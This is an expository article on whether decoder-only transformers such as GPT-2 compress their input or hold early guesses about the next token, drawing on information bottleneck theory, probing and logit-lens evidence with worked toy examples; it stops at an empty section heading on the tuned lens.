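# Do autoregressive transformers compress their input or predict their output? The information bottleneck view

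## The question and the terms it needs

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, the program that runs the network picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. GPT and most of the chatbots that came after it work this way. Nearly all of them are decoder-only transformers, in which the text passes through a stack of layers as a set of vectors.

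Researchers describe those vectors in two ways. In the first, the vectors become guesses about the next token almost at once, and the remaining layers improve the guesses. In the second, they summarize the text so far, and each layer removes more of what does not help predict the continuation. The choice affects whether someone interpreting a model's internals would look in the middle layers for a draft of the output or for what remains of the input.

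### One sentence through a transformer

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for each step of a transformer's computation. If each word in "The dogs sleep then bark" is one token, the model first looks up the five tokens in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. In the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the table has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers. The five words become five vectors, and GPT-2 adds to each a vector that encodes the word's position.

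Each of the five vectors starts a residual stream, the running sum at that position. Every layer adds two terms to it:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes, the state after any layer therefore equals the initial vector plus every update so far. Because nothing overwrites the stream, whatever one layer writes stays in place until another layer writes its negative, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They saw hints that some attention heads and neurons clear information this way.

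Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. At "then", each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel) computes weights for "The", "dogs", "sleep" and "then" that sum to one. It gives no weight to "bark", because attention at a position can use only that position and earlier ones. The head multiplies the vectors at those four positions by a learned matrix and adds the weighted average of the results to the stream at "then". If most of the weight falls on "dogs", the vector at "then" now contains some information about dogs. The feed-forward block that follows transforms the vector at each position separately.

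After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector at each position into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. At the position of "then", the correct next token is "bark".

The model does this at every position at the same time. The vector at "dogs", for example, ends as a distribution over the word after "dogs". Each vector therefore enters as token i and has to leave as a prediction of token i+1. GPT-2 makes this shift easy to see because it uses the same matrix (transposed) for unembedding as for embedding. Unembedding the vector for "dogs" before the first layer would give back little except "dogs", so the layers have to move the vector from there to "sleep".

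A token state is the vector that a layer outputs at one position. A layer state is the set of token states that a layer outputs across all positions.

### The two descriptions

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed the predictive-space description in *interpreting GPT* (2020), after converting GPT-2's intermediate token states into vocabulary scores and finding that many already looked like plausible continuations. The post also argues from the architecture that "GPT has a deadline", because the more layers a model uses on something that resembles token i, the fewer remain for producing token i+1. From this, nostalgebraist suggested, labelling the idea speculative, that the model converts its input into a predicted output immediately and uses the remaining layers to refine its guesses.

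The description of transformers as compressing their input comes from the information bottleneck principle, under which the ideal representation is the smallest summary of the input that can still predict the output. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) applied this principle to token states in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They argued that token states lose information about the input and gain information about the output as they move up through the layers. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes the process as a chain from context to summary to prediction, and *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) treats all of language-model training as lossy compression. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that a real model can fall short of the ideal by dropping information relevant to the prediction or by keeping irrelevant information.

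A toy language makes the contrast concrete. Suppose that text consists of four sentences, all equally common:

- The cat sleeps then purrs
- The cats sleep then purr
- The dog sleeps then barks
- The dogs sleep then bark

After "The dogs", the next word depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural, and a plural subject takes "sleep". Under the predictive-space description, the token state at "dogs" soon favours "sleep" over "sleeps". Under the compression description, the state comes to encode that the subject is plural and loses the difference between dogs and cats.

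The two descriptions are less opposed than they sound, because one concerns format (whether we can read the state as a guess about the output) and the other concerns quantity (how much of the input is left). A vector that favours "sleep" also records that the subject is plural. A state could look like a guess in vocabulary terms and still contain every detail of the input elsewhere in its 1,600 numbers. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models, embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the others free for other uses. The deadline argument shows that the state must contain a guess by the end, but not that it must lose the input.

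### What a position holds for later positions

Keeping information about the input is also useful, because later predictions may need it. In the toy language, species makes no difference to the word right after "dogs", but it determines whether the word after "then" is "bark" or "purr". The streams at "sleep" and "then" start from words that are the same for cats and dogs. Only the stream at "dogs" starts with the species, so attention has to copy it from there to predict the word after "then". Voita and colleagues accordingly give a token state two roles, predicting its own output and preserving what other positions will need to build theirs.

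Training rewards both, because the loss adds up the prediction errors at all positions, and the learning signal from the error at "then" runs back through attention to the computation at "dogs". In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call it pre-caching when a model computes features at one position that are irrelevant there but useful later. The rival hypothesis, "breadcrumbs", is that the features that best serve the present prediction happen to be useful at later positions too.

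To tell these apart, they trained models with the backward training signal between positions blocked. On a synthetic task designed to require advance preparation, ordinary models reached almost zero error, while the blocked models did little better than a model that always answers zero. On natural language, blocking the signal barely hurt models of about GPT-2's size, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation, but the drop in performance was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. That is still small by present standards, so today's models may well do some preparation for later tokens.

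In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) define a feature as useless for next-token prediction if some optimal next-token predictor does not compute it. By this definition, species is a useless feature at "dogs". They also identify another way such features can arise, which they call circuit sharing. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position can also appear at positions where it does not help.

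This complicates the description of transformers as compressing their input by discarding irrelevant detail, because whether a detail is irrelevant depends on what is being predicted. A detail that doesn't help predict the next token can still help predict the rest of the text.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

The entropy of a variable Y measures uncertainty about its value. If the possible values have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p. The subject in the toy language is equally likely to be any of four words, so its entropy is 2 bits. The verb that follows is equally likely to be "sleeps" or "sleep", so its entropy is 1 bit. Entropy is lower when the probabilities are uneven. For example, four options with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits.

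Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The verb is uncertain by 1 bit before the subject is known and by 0 bits afterwards, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit, although the subject itself carries 2 bits. A summary that records only whether the subject is singular or plural has 1 bit of mutual information with the subject and 1 bit with the verb. It therefore halves the information about the input without making the next prediction worse, but it provides no information about the choice between "barking" and "purring".

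KL divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), measures how far one probability distribution Q is from another, P. Suppose the next word is "bark" or "run", with probability 1/2 each, and a model gives 1/2 to "bark", 1/4 to "run" and 1/4 to "purr". "Bark" contributes nothing to the sum, because the two distributions agree on it. "Run" contributes 1/2 × log₂ 2, and the total is 0.5 bits. The measure is not symmetric. If P and Q are exchanged, the divergence is infinite, because the model gives "purr" a probability of 1/4 when its true probability is 0. Anyone who uses KL divergence to compare a middle layer's guess with the final output therefore has to state which distribution is P and which is Q.

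The training loss combines these quantities. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. In the example, it is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.5 bits, which is the entropy of the true distribution (1 bit) plus the KL divergence (0.5 bits). *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves the general version of this identity for whole documents. The entropy depends only on the text, so training can reduce only the KL term.

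No term in this loss rewards discarding information about the input, so if trained networks do compress their input, something other than an explicit compression objective must cause it. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) call this point striking in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, where they discuss similar claims about image and other classifiers.

### Why a token state and a layer state behave differently

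The data processing inequality states that no computation on data can increase the data's mutual information with anything else. It applies to layer states because the model computes each layer state from the one below. No higher layer can therefore recover information about the input that a whole layer has lost.

A single token state has no such limit, because attention can bring in information from other positions. The stream at "then" starts with no information about dogs and gains some. Voita and colleagues observed a more surprising case in masked language models, which learn to fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. Information about a token's identity decreased through the lower layers at that token's own position, then returned in the top two layers. They remark that an entire layer could not regain lost information in this way, and infer that the recovered information came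 from other tokens in the context.

A token state can also lose information that the layer state keeps. If the position of "then" has already copied the species, the token state at "dogs" can drop it and the layer state will still have it. No other position can use the top-layer state at "dogs", because attention in each layer reads only the output of the layer below. A measurement showing that token states lose information about their input tokens is therefore weak evidence about what the model as a whole has lost.

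### Three meanings of "discarded"

Statements that a model "discards" its input run together three questions, and different experiments answer them.

In the strict sense, information about species is absent from the vector at "dogs" if "cats" in the same place would have produced exactly the same vector. No reader, however powerful, could then tell the two apart. This standard is demanding because many ordinary networks with fixed weights can store a whole input in arbitrarily fine variations of their states, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain. They also explain that mutual information does not change when a reversible function scrambles its variables. For text or any other discrete input, the mutual information between input and state in such a network is therefore constant, whatever the network has learned.

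A message can contain information that is hard to read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in cipher, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but is useless to anyone who cannot break the cipher. The paper therefore defines usable information relative to a family of readers, as the amount by which seeing the message improves the predictions of the best reader in the family. Decrypting the message increases its usable information but leaves the mutual information unchanged. Layers in a network can have the same effect. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that a learned representation cannot have more Shannon information about a target than the input had, but it can have more usable information. If a simple reader fails to find the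 species at "dogs", the species may still be there in a form that this reader cannot use.

A model's state may contain information that the model does not use. The usual tool for finding information in a state is a probe, a small model trained to read off a chosen property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that a probe's success is weak evidence that the model uses the property. Sentence encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another also encoded linguistic properties that the task did not require, and in synthetic tests they encoded properties that varied as random noise. Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the property from the representation and measures the effect on the model's main task.

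In a transformer, the result of erasing information from a single token state can be ambiguous. If someone erases species from the state at "dogs" and the model still predicts "bark", the model may not have used species, or attention may have copied it to "then" a few layers earlier.

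## What the information bottleneck principle says about a next-token predictor

Lossy compression needs a rule for which details matter. In rate distortion theory, the standard approach, the user supplies a function that scores how bad each error is, and the theory gives the fewest bits that keep the average score below a chosen limit. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected that people rarely know the right function. Nobody can list which components of a speech sound a listener's brain uses, for example. They proposed choosing a second variable Y instead, and treating a detail of the input X as relevant to the extent that it helps predict Y. In a speech recording, for example, the words are relevant if Y is the transcript, while the qualities of the voice are relevant if Y is the speaker's identity.

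For a language model, X is the context so far, and the obvious choice for Y is the next token. Choosing a different Y changes the results a good deal.

### The objective and the information curve

Let T be a summary of X. A program computes T from X, possibly with some random noise, and has no other source of information about Y. The bottleneck method looks for the T that minimizes

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

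The first term is the number of bits that T contains about the input, and the second is the number it contains about the output Y. The parameter β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first, so a detail is worth keeping if it adds at least 1/β bits to the second term for each bit it adds to the first. At β = 0, the best summary is the same for every input. As β grows, the best summary makes finer distinctions between inputs, but only those that carry information about Y.

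*On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that the bottleneck's use of mutual information rested at first on intuition and was later connected to coding under logarithmic loss. Language models also train on logarithmic loss, so the principle fits them fairly naturally.

The information curve gives the largest number of bits about Y that a summary can contain for each number of bits it keeps about X. It starts at zero, rises less and less steeply, and levels off at I(X;Y), the total information that the input contains about the output. A summary below the curve keeps more bits about X than it needs for the bits it contains about Y. The slope of the curve at the point that a given β selects is 1/β.

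A summary T is a sufficient statistic if it predicts Y as well as the whole input X does, meaning P(Y|T) = P(Y|X) for every input that can occur. Then I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). The minimal sufficient statistic is the sufficient summary with the fewest bits about X, and it lies where the curve reaches its maximum. It groups two contexts together exactly when they give the next token the same probabilities.

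According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), the bottleneck method allows T to be random and to capture only part of I(X;Y) because exact minimal sufficient statistics are rare. For a finite set of contexts, an exact grouping by next-token probabilities always exists. In real text, though, it would merge almost nothing, because hardly any two contexts give all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens exactly the same probabilities. A useful bottleneck therefore has to merge contexts whose predictions are similar but not identical.

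Tishby and colleagues worked out what "close" means. The best summary assigns input x to group t with probability

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp(−β D(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)))

where D is the KL divergence between what x predicts and what the group predicts. They did not assume KL divergence as the measure of error; it came out of the minimization. Two contexts with no words in common belong together if similar tokens follow them. The formula is circular, because a group's prediction is the average of the predictions of its members, and the membership depends on the group's prediction. Tishby and colleagues gave an algorithm that alternates between the two until they settle, though it may settle on a solution that is not the best one.

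An optimal bottleneck both compresses and predicts, because it sorts contexts into groups and gives each group a distribution over the next token. In the exact case, each group contains all the contexts with the same next-token distribution, so a perfect model's output distribution is itself the minimal sufficient statistic of its context. The two descriptions of a transformer therefore agree about an ideal output and can differ only about the layers before it.

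### Four contexts in two pairs

Suppose a context consists of two tokens, A or B followed by x or y, and the four contexts Ax, Ay, Bx and By are equally likely. The next token is either 0 or 1. It is 0 with probability 0.9 if the first token is A and with probability 0.1 if the first token is B, regardless of the second token.

The context has an entropy of 2 bits. Since 0 and 1 are equally common overall, the next token has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the context reduces this to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between context and next token is about 0.53 bits.

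| What the summary keeps | Bits about the context | Bits about the next token | Bits about the next two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tokens | 2 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| The first token | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| The second token | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The first token, with a 10% chance of error | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the first token merges Ax with Ay and Bx with By. This halves the information about the context without making the next token harder to predict, so the first token is the minimal sufficient statistic. Keeping only the second token also halves the information about the context, but it doesn't help predict the next token.

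The noisy summary in the fourth row also lies on the information curve. It keeps 0.47 fewer bits about the context than an exact copy of the first token, and 0.21 fewer bits about the next token. For β below about 1.56, the best summary is empty. Above that value, it is a noisy copy of the first token, with an error rate that shrinks towards zero as β increases. The best summary never includes the second token, because that would add one bit about the context without helping to predict the next token.

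### The next token or the whole continuation

Now let the token after next repeat the second token of the context, so that Ax continues with "0x" or "1x". The last column of the table treats these two output tokens together as Y. The context now has 1.53 bits of information about Y, but the summary that keeps only the first token has 0.53. Merging contexts with the same first token, which previously lost no information about the output, now loses one bit. The summary is still enough to predict the next token as well as the full context allows, but a prediction of the token after that has only a 50% chance of being right.

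If the bottleneck can hold only one bit, the ranking of the summaries reverses. The second token provides one bit of information about the two-token future, while the first token provides about half a bit. An optimal one-bit bottleneck for this future would therefore drop the detail that the next token depends on.

The two cases differ only in Y, so whether a detail of the input is irrelevant depends on the output being predicted. Hong (2026) makes the same distinction more generally in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, where sufficiency for several future tokens is a stronger condition than sufficiency for one. A model can drop any detail that does not change the next-token distribution and still be a perfect next-token predictor. It can also keep such details in directions that the unembedding ignores, without affecting the training loss at that position.

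Hong shows that the directions the unembedding ignores can matter in newer designs that, for some steps, feed the state back into the model instead of emitting a token. In his example, the state drifts randomly along those directions, and the expected squared error of a forecast of the state grows in proportion to the number of steps, even though the next-token prediction stays perfect.

For some sources of text the two targets agree. An example in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* amounts to choosing one of two biased coins at random and tossing it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. After two heads and one tail, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is the first coin, and the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. These odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, so that difference is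 a sufficient statistic for the next toss. It reduces the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses to 11 values. It is also sufficient for all later tosses, because past tosses help predict future ones only by indicating which coin was chosen.

Language is closer to the four contexts than to the coins, because a detail such as the species in the toy language may matter only several tokens later. The right target also depends on which layer of the transformer the summary comes from. The top-layer state at each position is used only to predict the next token. Later positions can attend to the states in lower layers, so the target for those states should also include the longer continuation.

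Studies that apply the principle to real models define the output differently. Voita and colleagues used the next token. *Learning is Forgetting* uses the text that follows, because a model receives a learning signal from all of it during training. Losing information about the input may not hurt prediction of the next token but may hurt prediction of the text after it, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

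*Learning is Forgetting* also scores how well a model compresses by dividing its information about the output by its information about the input. A score of 1 means the two amounts are equal. The paper acknowledges that this limit is generally looser than the true information curve, and the four contexts show the gap. With the next token as Y, keeping the first token scores only 0.53, although no summary of that size predicts better. The noisy copy of the first token predicts worse but scores higher, at 0.60. So a model can compress optimally and still score low, and a rising score alone doesn't show that a model is getting closer to the curve.

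### Layers as a chain

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) applied the method to neural networks by treating each layer as a summary of the one below. A feedforward network computes layer 1 from the input, layer 2 from layer 1, and so on to the prediction. Each stage depends on earlier stages only through the one just before it, so the sequence from input to prediction forms a Markov chain.

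The data processing inequality follows from the chain in a few lines. Let A be the state of one layer and B the state of the layer above it. The chain rule for mutual information splits what A and B together tell about Y in two ways:

I(Y;A,B) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;B|A)

I(Y;A,B) = I(Y;B) + I(Y;A|B)

The network computes B from A, so B adds nothing about Y for someone who already has A, and I(Y;B|A) is zero. Setting the two lines equal then gives

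I(Y;B) = I(Y;A) − I(Y;A|B)

The last term cannot be negative, so B has at most as much information about Y as A has. The equation also gives the exact size of the loss, which is whatever A could still add for someone who has only B. Repeating the step up the network gives

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;T₁) ≥ I(Y;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(Y;Ŷ)

where T₁ and T₂ are the layer states and Ŷ is the prediction. The same derivation with X in place of Y shows that information about the input cannot increase either. What the layers can change is how much irrelevant detail accompanies the information about the next token and how easily the next layer can use it.

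Tishby and Zaslavsky recommended that each layer keep as much information about Y as possible while keeping as little as possible about the layer below, so that moving up the network resembles lowering β step by step. They saw no reason to think existing training methods reached this optimum, but believed trained networks moved toward it. Later work developed this into a disputed claim that training has two phases.

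The information bottleneck argument for compression is statistical. With n training examples, a summary T of the input X can seem to have more information about the output Y than it really has, by an amount on the order of K|Y|/√n. |Y| is the number of possible outputs, and K, roughly 2 to the power I(X;T), is the effective number of different summaries. Compression lowers K, which tightens the guarantee that the network will do well on new data.

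This reasoning suits the networks it was meant for, which sort detailed inputs such as images into far simpler categories. It is of little use for language models. With 50,257 possible tokens and ten trillion training tokens, and ignoring the constant factor that the formula omits, the bound on the error stays below one bit only if the model uses no more than about 60 different summaries of the context. Those summaries could carry only about 6 bits of information about the context, too few for any serious language model. Compression may help language models generalize for other reasons, but this bound is not evidence that it does.

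#### Residual connections and single positions

Residual connections carry old information past each block, but they don't break the chain as long as the layer state includes the residual stream. The new layer state is the old one plus updates that the model computes from it, so it depends only on the old state and the derivation still holds.

The chain does break if one measures only the output of each feed-forward block and leaves out the residual stream to which the block adds it. Information can then bypass the measured outputs and reappear in a later block. In *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) note more generally that the analysis covers networks with skip connections as long as one groups the neurons so that each group depends only on the group before.

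A single token state does not form a chain with the token state below it, because it can also depend on earlier positions. The derivation therefore fails for token states, and a new state can contain information that the old one lacked. In the four contexts, the stream at the second position starts with x or y, so it has 1 bit about the context and none about the next token. If attention then copies the first token into it, the stream has 2 bits about the context and 0.53 bits about the next token. The layer state, which covers both positions, had 2 bits and 0.53 bits from the start.

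In this example, the token state gained information about both the input and the output in the same step. If a later layer removes x or y, the state will be the minimal sufficient statistic, with 1 bit about the context and 0.53 bits about the next token. One position's information about the context can therefore rise and then fall without contradiction.

### What sufficiency leaves open

A sufficient state makes a good prediction possible, but the rest of the model still has to produce it. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* separates the two with a formula from earlier work. Write Q(Y|T) for the distribution that the model actually produces from the summary T. The expected loss beyond the unavoidable minimum is then

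I(X;Y|T) + average of D(P(Y|T) ‖ Q(Y|T))

The first term is the predictive information that the summary has lost. The second is the error of the prediction head, the part of the model that turns the summary into probabilities.

The paper's numerical example corresponds to a bad merger of the four contexts. Suppose the summary keeps only the second token, so Ax and Bx look the same. The true probabilities of the token 0 after them are 0.9 and 0.1, and the best single prediction for both is 0.5. Merging them adds an average of 0.53 bits of loss per prediction, which no head can remove. If the head outputs 0.6 instead of 0.5, it adds about 0.03 bits more, and better training of the head can remove only this extra loss.

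Even a well-trained head can be limited in the output distributions it can express. *What do your logits know?* refers to earlier work on this constraint, known as the "softmax bottleneck". In the largest GPT-2, for example, the unembedding computes 50,257 logits as a linear function of 1,600 numbers. A state might contain everything relevant to the next token in a form that this linear step cannot turn into the right distribution.

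*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* mainly examines whether attention produces sufficient summaries. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors called values. Suppose that one earlier position holds the information the model needs, and that each attention weight is the correct probability that its position is the one. The head's output is then the estimate of that information with the smallest expected squared error. The paper shows that minimizing this error does not make the output sufficient for prediction.

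Averaging can merge cases that later steps need to tell apart. If the values −1 and 1 are equally probable, their average is 0. A later step that squares its input gets 0 from this average, whereas the average of the two squares is 1. The head's output is the same as if both values had been 0. Other heads and the residual stream may preserve the difference, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

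Averaging loses nothing in one construction, where each value vector is the next-token distribution that would hold if its position were the right source. With distributions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the average is (0.65, 0.15, 0.20), which is the correct prediction over three tokens. This would literally be predictive space, with attention averaging complete predictions. The paper offers the construction as an illustration of what attention could compute, and leaves open whether trained heads satisfy its assumptions.

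Sufficiency also doesn't determine a state's format. Hong shows that multiplying a state by any invertible matrix and the unembedding by its inverse leaves every prediction unchanged. Rotating a middle layer's state in this way would preserve its information, but applying the original unembedding to it could then produce nonsense. The bottleneck principle therefore can neither support nor refute nostalgebraist's claim that intermediate states look like guesses about the next token.

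### Why training does not minimize the bottleneck objective

The training loss from the previous section is known as cross-entropy. Kolchinsky and colleagues write this loss in terms of a hidden layer T as

cross-entropy = H(Y|T) + average of D(P(Y|T) ‖ Q(Y|T))

The entropy H(Y|T) equals H(Y) − I(T;Y), and H(Y) depends only on the data. Reducing the loss therefore raises a lower bound on I(T;Y), the second quantity in the bottleneck objective. The first quantity, I(X;T), does not appear in the loss. In Tishby's formula, training corresponds to an unlimited β, where any amount of detail about the input is acceptable if it improves prediction even slightly, and the penalty for useless detail is negligible.

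On the four contexts, a model that keeps both tokens and a model that keeps only the first can each reach the minimum cross-entropy loss of 0.47 bits, so that loss doesn't distinguish them. The second model is better under the bottleneck objective at every finite β.

Kolchinsky and colleagues observed the same thing on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a network in which all information had to pass through a hidden layer of two noisy units, with and without a penalty on I(X;T). With cross-entropy alone, the layer kept about 11.5 bits about the image, although naming one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits. The images of each digit formed a spread-out cloud. Even a small penalty shrank each cloud to a compact cluster and removed the surplus information, with no loss in prediction.

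That result shows that a network can predict well without compressing its input, in practice as well as in theory. But the network is tiny and its task is simple, so it does not show that a large transformer also keeps surplus detail. Determining whether trained language models compress their input anyway requires measurements on those models.

The common statement that language modelling is compression refers to lossless compression of text with the help of a model, so it does not settle the question either. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove a precise version in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. If a model's loss on complete texts exceeds their entropy by δ bits, its probabilities can be used to build a code whose average length exceeds the entropy by at most δ + 2 bits. Conversely, a code of this quality that also preserves the alphabetical order of texts yields a predictor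 that is at least as good. The decoder for such a code recovers every token exactly, but the model's hidden states may discard a great deal or nothing at all.

### When the input determines the output

The bottleneck behaves oddly when the input fully determines the output. If the probability of 0.9 in the four-context example were 1, each bit of information about the first token would also be a bit about the next token. The information curve would then rise with slope 1 until it reached H(Y) and stay flat after that.

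Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that this shape makes the method much less useful. Every finite β above 1 selects the same point, the corner where T is a copy of the answer, so varying β no longer traces the curve. At every point along the rising line, one of the best summaries is a trivial one that gives the answer with some fixed probability and is otherwise blank. When the input determines the output, the objective also gives no reason to merge similar classes first, so an optimal summary of photographs need not merge border collies with golden retrievers before it merges either with teapots. If a network makes no errors, all its layers have the full H(Y) bits about the output, so they can differ only in how much other information they keep.

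In many image classification tasks, the input determines the output, since each picture has one correct label. This is mostly not true of language, because several tokens could follow almost any context. If every output has some probability after every input, the information bottleneck curve bends everywhere, and different values of β select different summaries. At some positions, such as the last part of a long word, the context almost determines the next token. There the results of Kolchinsky and colleagues hold approximately, and the deviations shrink as the next token becomes more certain.

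The degenerate case can also arise from a finite corpus, where nearly every long context occurs once and so has exactly one next token. The context then determines the next token in the corpus, even though it does not in the language. Kolchinsky and colleagues raise this problem for classification datasets, in which most inputs occur only once. Estimates of I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for a language model on whole contexts would have the same problem. *Learning is Forgetting* uses stretches of at most four tokens, because there are too many whole contexts to handle and many occur only once. Most of its estimates use single tokens, so their X is a small part of the model's context.

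## Reading intermediate layers as guesses about the next token

Testing Nostalgebraist's claim about the format of token states requires a way to read that format. A lens does this by translating an intermediate token state into scores over the vocabulary. Several lenses exist, and the same state can look like a sensible guess under one and like noise under another.

### The logit lens in GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist took the last step of the model's computation and applied it early. If h is the token state after some layer, the logit lens is

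LogitLens(h) = softmax(W · LayerNorm(h))

where W is the unembedding and LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model applies to its final state just before unembedding it. The final state is h plus the updates from all the remaining layers, so the lens gives the prediction that the model would make if those updates were zero. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, a masked language model, had introduced essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

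Nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as input. In the lowest layers, the top-scoring token was sometimes nonsense and sometimes a shallow guess with the right part of speech or register. Higher layers gave better guesses, which converged on the model's own output whether or not that output was right. After "GPT-3, an", the early candidates included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the guess changed from "oreceptor" to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it changed from "million" to a comma, although the text continued with "billion".

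To see how early the model narrows down the next token, nostalgebraist checked how highly each layer ranked the model's final top token. At most positions, this token was already near the top of the 50,257 candidates by the middle layers, though not always first.

The post's strongest claim came from KL(final ‖ layer), the KL divergence with the model's final output as P and a layer's reading as Q. Before the first layer, some values were far above 30, where nostalgebraist capped the colour scale. They dropped abruptly after the first layer and then fell fairly smoothly through the remaining layers. Nostalgebraist concluded that a single layer had turned the input into something closer to the final output, 47 layers later, than to the input.

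One example did not fit this picture well. The prompt said that people sometimes mean a state of matter by "plasma", and then continued "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers, even though "when people say" repeated the earlier wording exactly. In another text that kept repeating itself, the repetition became visible only in the upper half of the network. To copy "plasma", the model must have kept some record of it at the earlier position, where attention can fetch it later, in a form that the lens did not show as a top guess.

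### From early guesses to predictive space

The logit lens need not work, since a network could rotate its intermediate states out of the format that the unembedding decodes. Nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the old format persists by default. Training also used weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights and so favours many small changes over one large one. For example, a change of size 1 in a single layer adds 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add only 0.1 in total.

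These reasons explain why the format stays the same and the readings change gradually. Because of them, nostalgebraist also expected the states to shift gradually from mostly resembling the input in the lower layers to mostly resembling the output in the upper layers. Instead, the input seemed to vanish after one layer, which led nostalgebraist to the idea of predictive space.

Nostalgebraist also considered whether a prediction could preserve the input. The state at "plasma" might record the word as "the kind of word that comes after plasma", which the model could later convert back. Nostalgebraist was not convinced, partly because GPT's layers do not share weights, so each would have to learn the conversion separately. Also, if early states were naive guesses about what follows the current word, they should decode to plausible next words, but just as often they decoded to nonsense such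 as "Garland". Nostalgebraist warned that token states may contain other information that vocabulary scores cannot reveal, so even the original evidence for predictive space was limited to what one lens could decode.

### Objections to the jump after the first layer

In the comments, a reader, Gurkenglas, objected that KL divergence is not a distance. It is asymmetric, and it violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. A large drop in KL(final ‖ layer) therefore doesn't mean the state has moved a long way towards the output.

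The size of the drop has a simpler explanation. Before the first layer, the lens gives nearly all the probability to the input token. Suppose the final output gives "sleep" a probability of 1/2, and the lens at the input gives it 2⁻⁶⁰. That token alone contributes 1/2 × 59 = 29.5 bits to the divergence. A uniform distribution over the vocabulary contains no guess about the next token, yet KL(final ‖ uniform) is at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits, so a first layer that only flattened the distribution would also produce a large drop.

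Gurkenglas and another reader suggested measuring KL(input ‖ layer) instead, and nostalgebraist added the results to the post. This divergence is roughly −log₂ of the probability that a layer's reading gives to the input token. It still jumped after the first layer, but by far less, and it stayed below 30 bits.

The input token's rank also fell quickly, but it often stayed in the hundreds or thousands instead of the tens of thousands. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a token ranked 1,000th is still in the top 2%. The first "plasma" in the copying example kept a strikingly high rank. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later layers can use them, but "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract did not fit this guess. The ranks of the first, second and third commas in the same passage also changed very differently across layers, so rarity alone cannot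 explain which tokens keep a high rank.

Another commenter argued that the jump comes from added context and would happen whatever format the model used. Before the first layer, the model has only one word to predict from at each position, so any prediction must be poor. The first layer's attention can bring in hundreds of words of context.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which complicates this argument. The vector that represents "plasma" as an input also raises the score of "plasma" as an output. If the stream kept this vector at full strength, the model would tend to repeat the word it had just read. Since this is rarely right, training pushes the model to cancel the vector, outweigh it or move its information to another direction. All three would make the input disappear from the lens, but information would be lost only if the model cancelled the vector without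 storing a copy elsewhere. A model with separate matrices could keep its input vector in the stream to the end with little effect on its predictions.

The jump is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 discards its input. The early guesses are better evidence for predictive space, but they depend on a lens that works much less well on other models.

### The tuned lens

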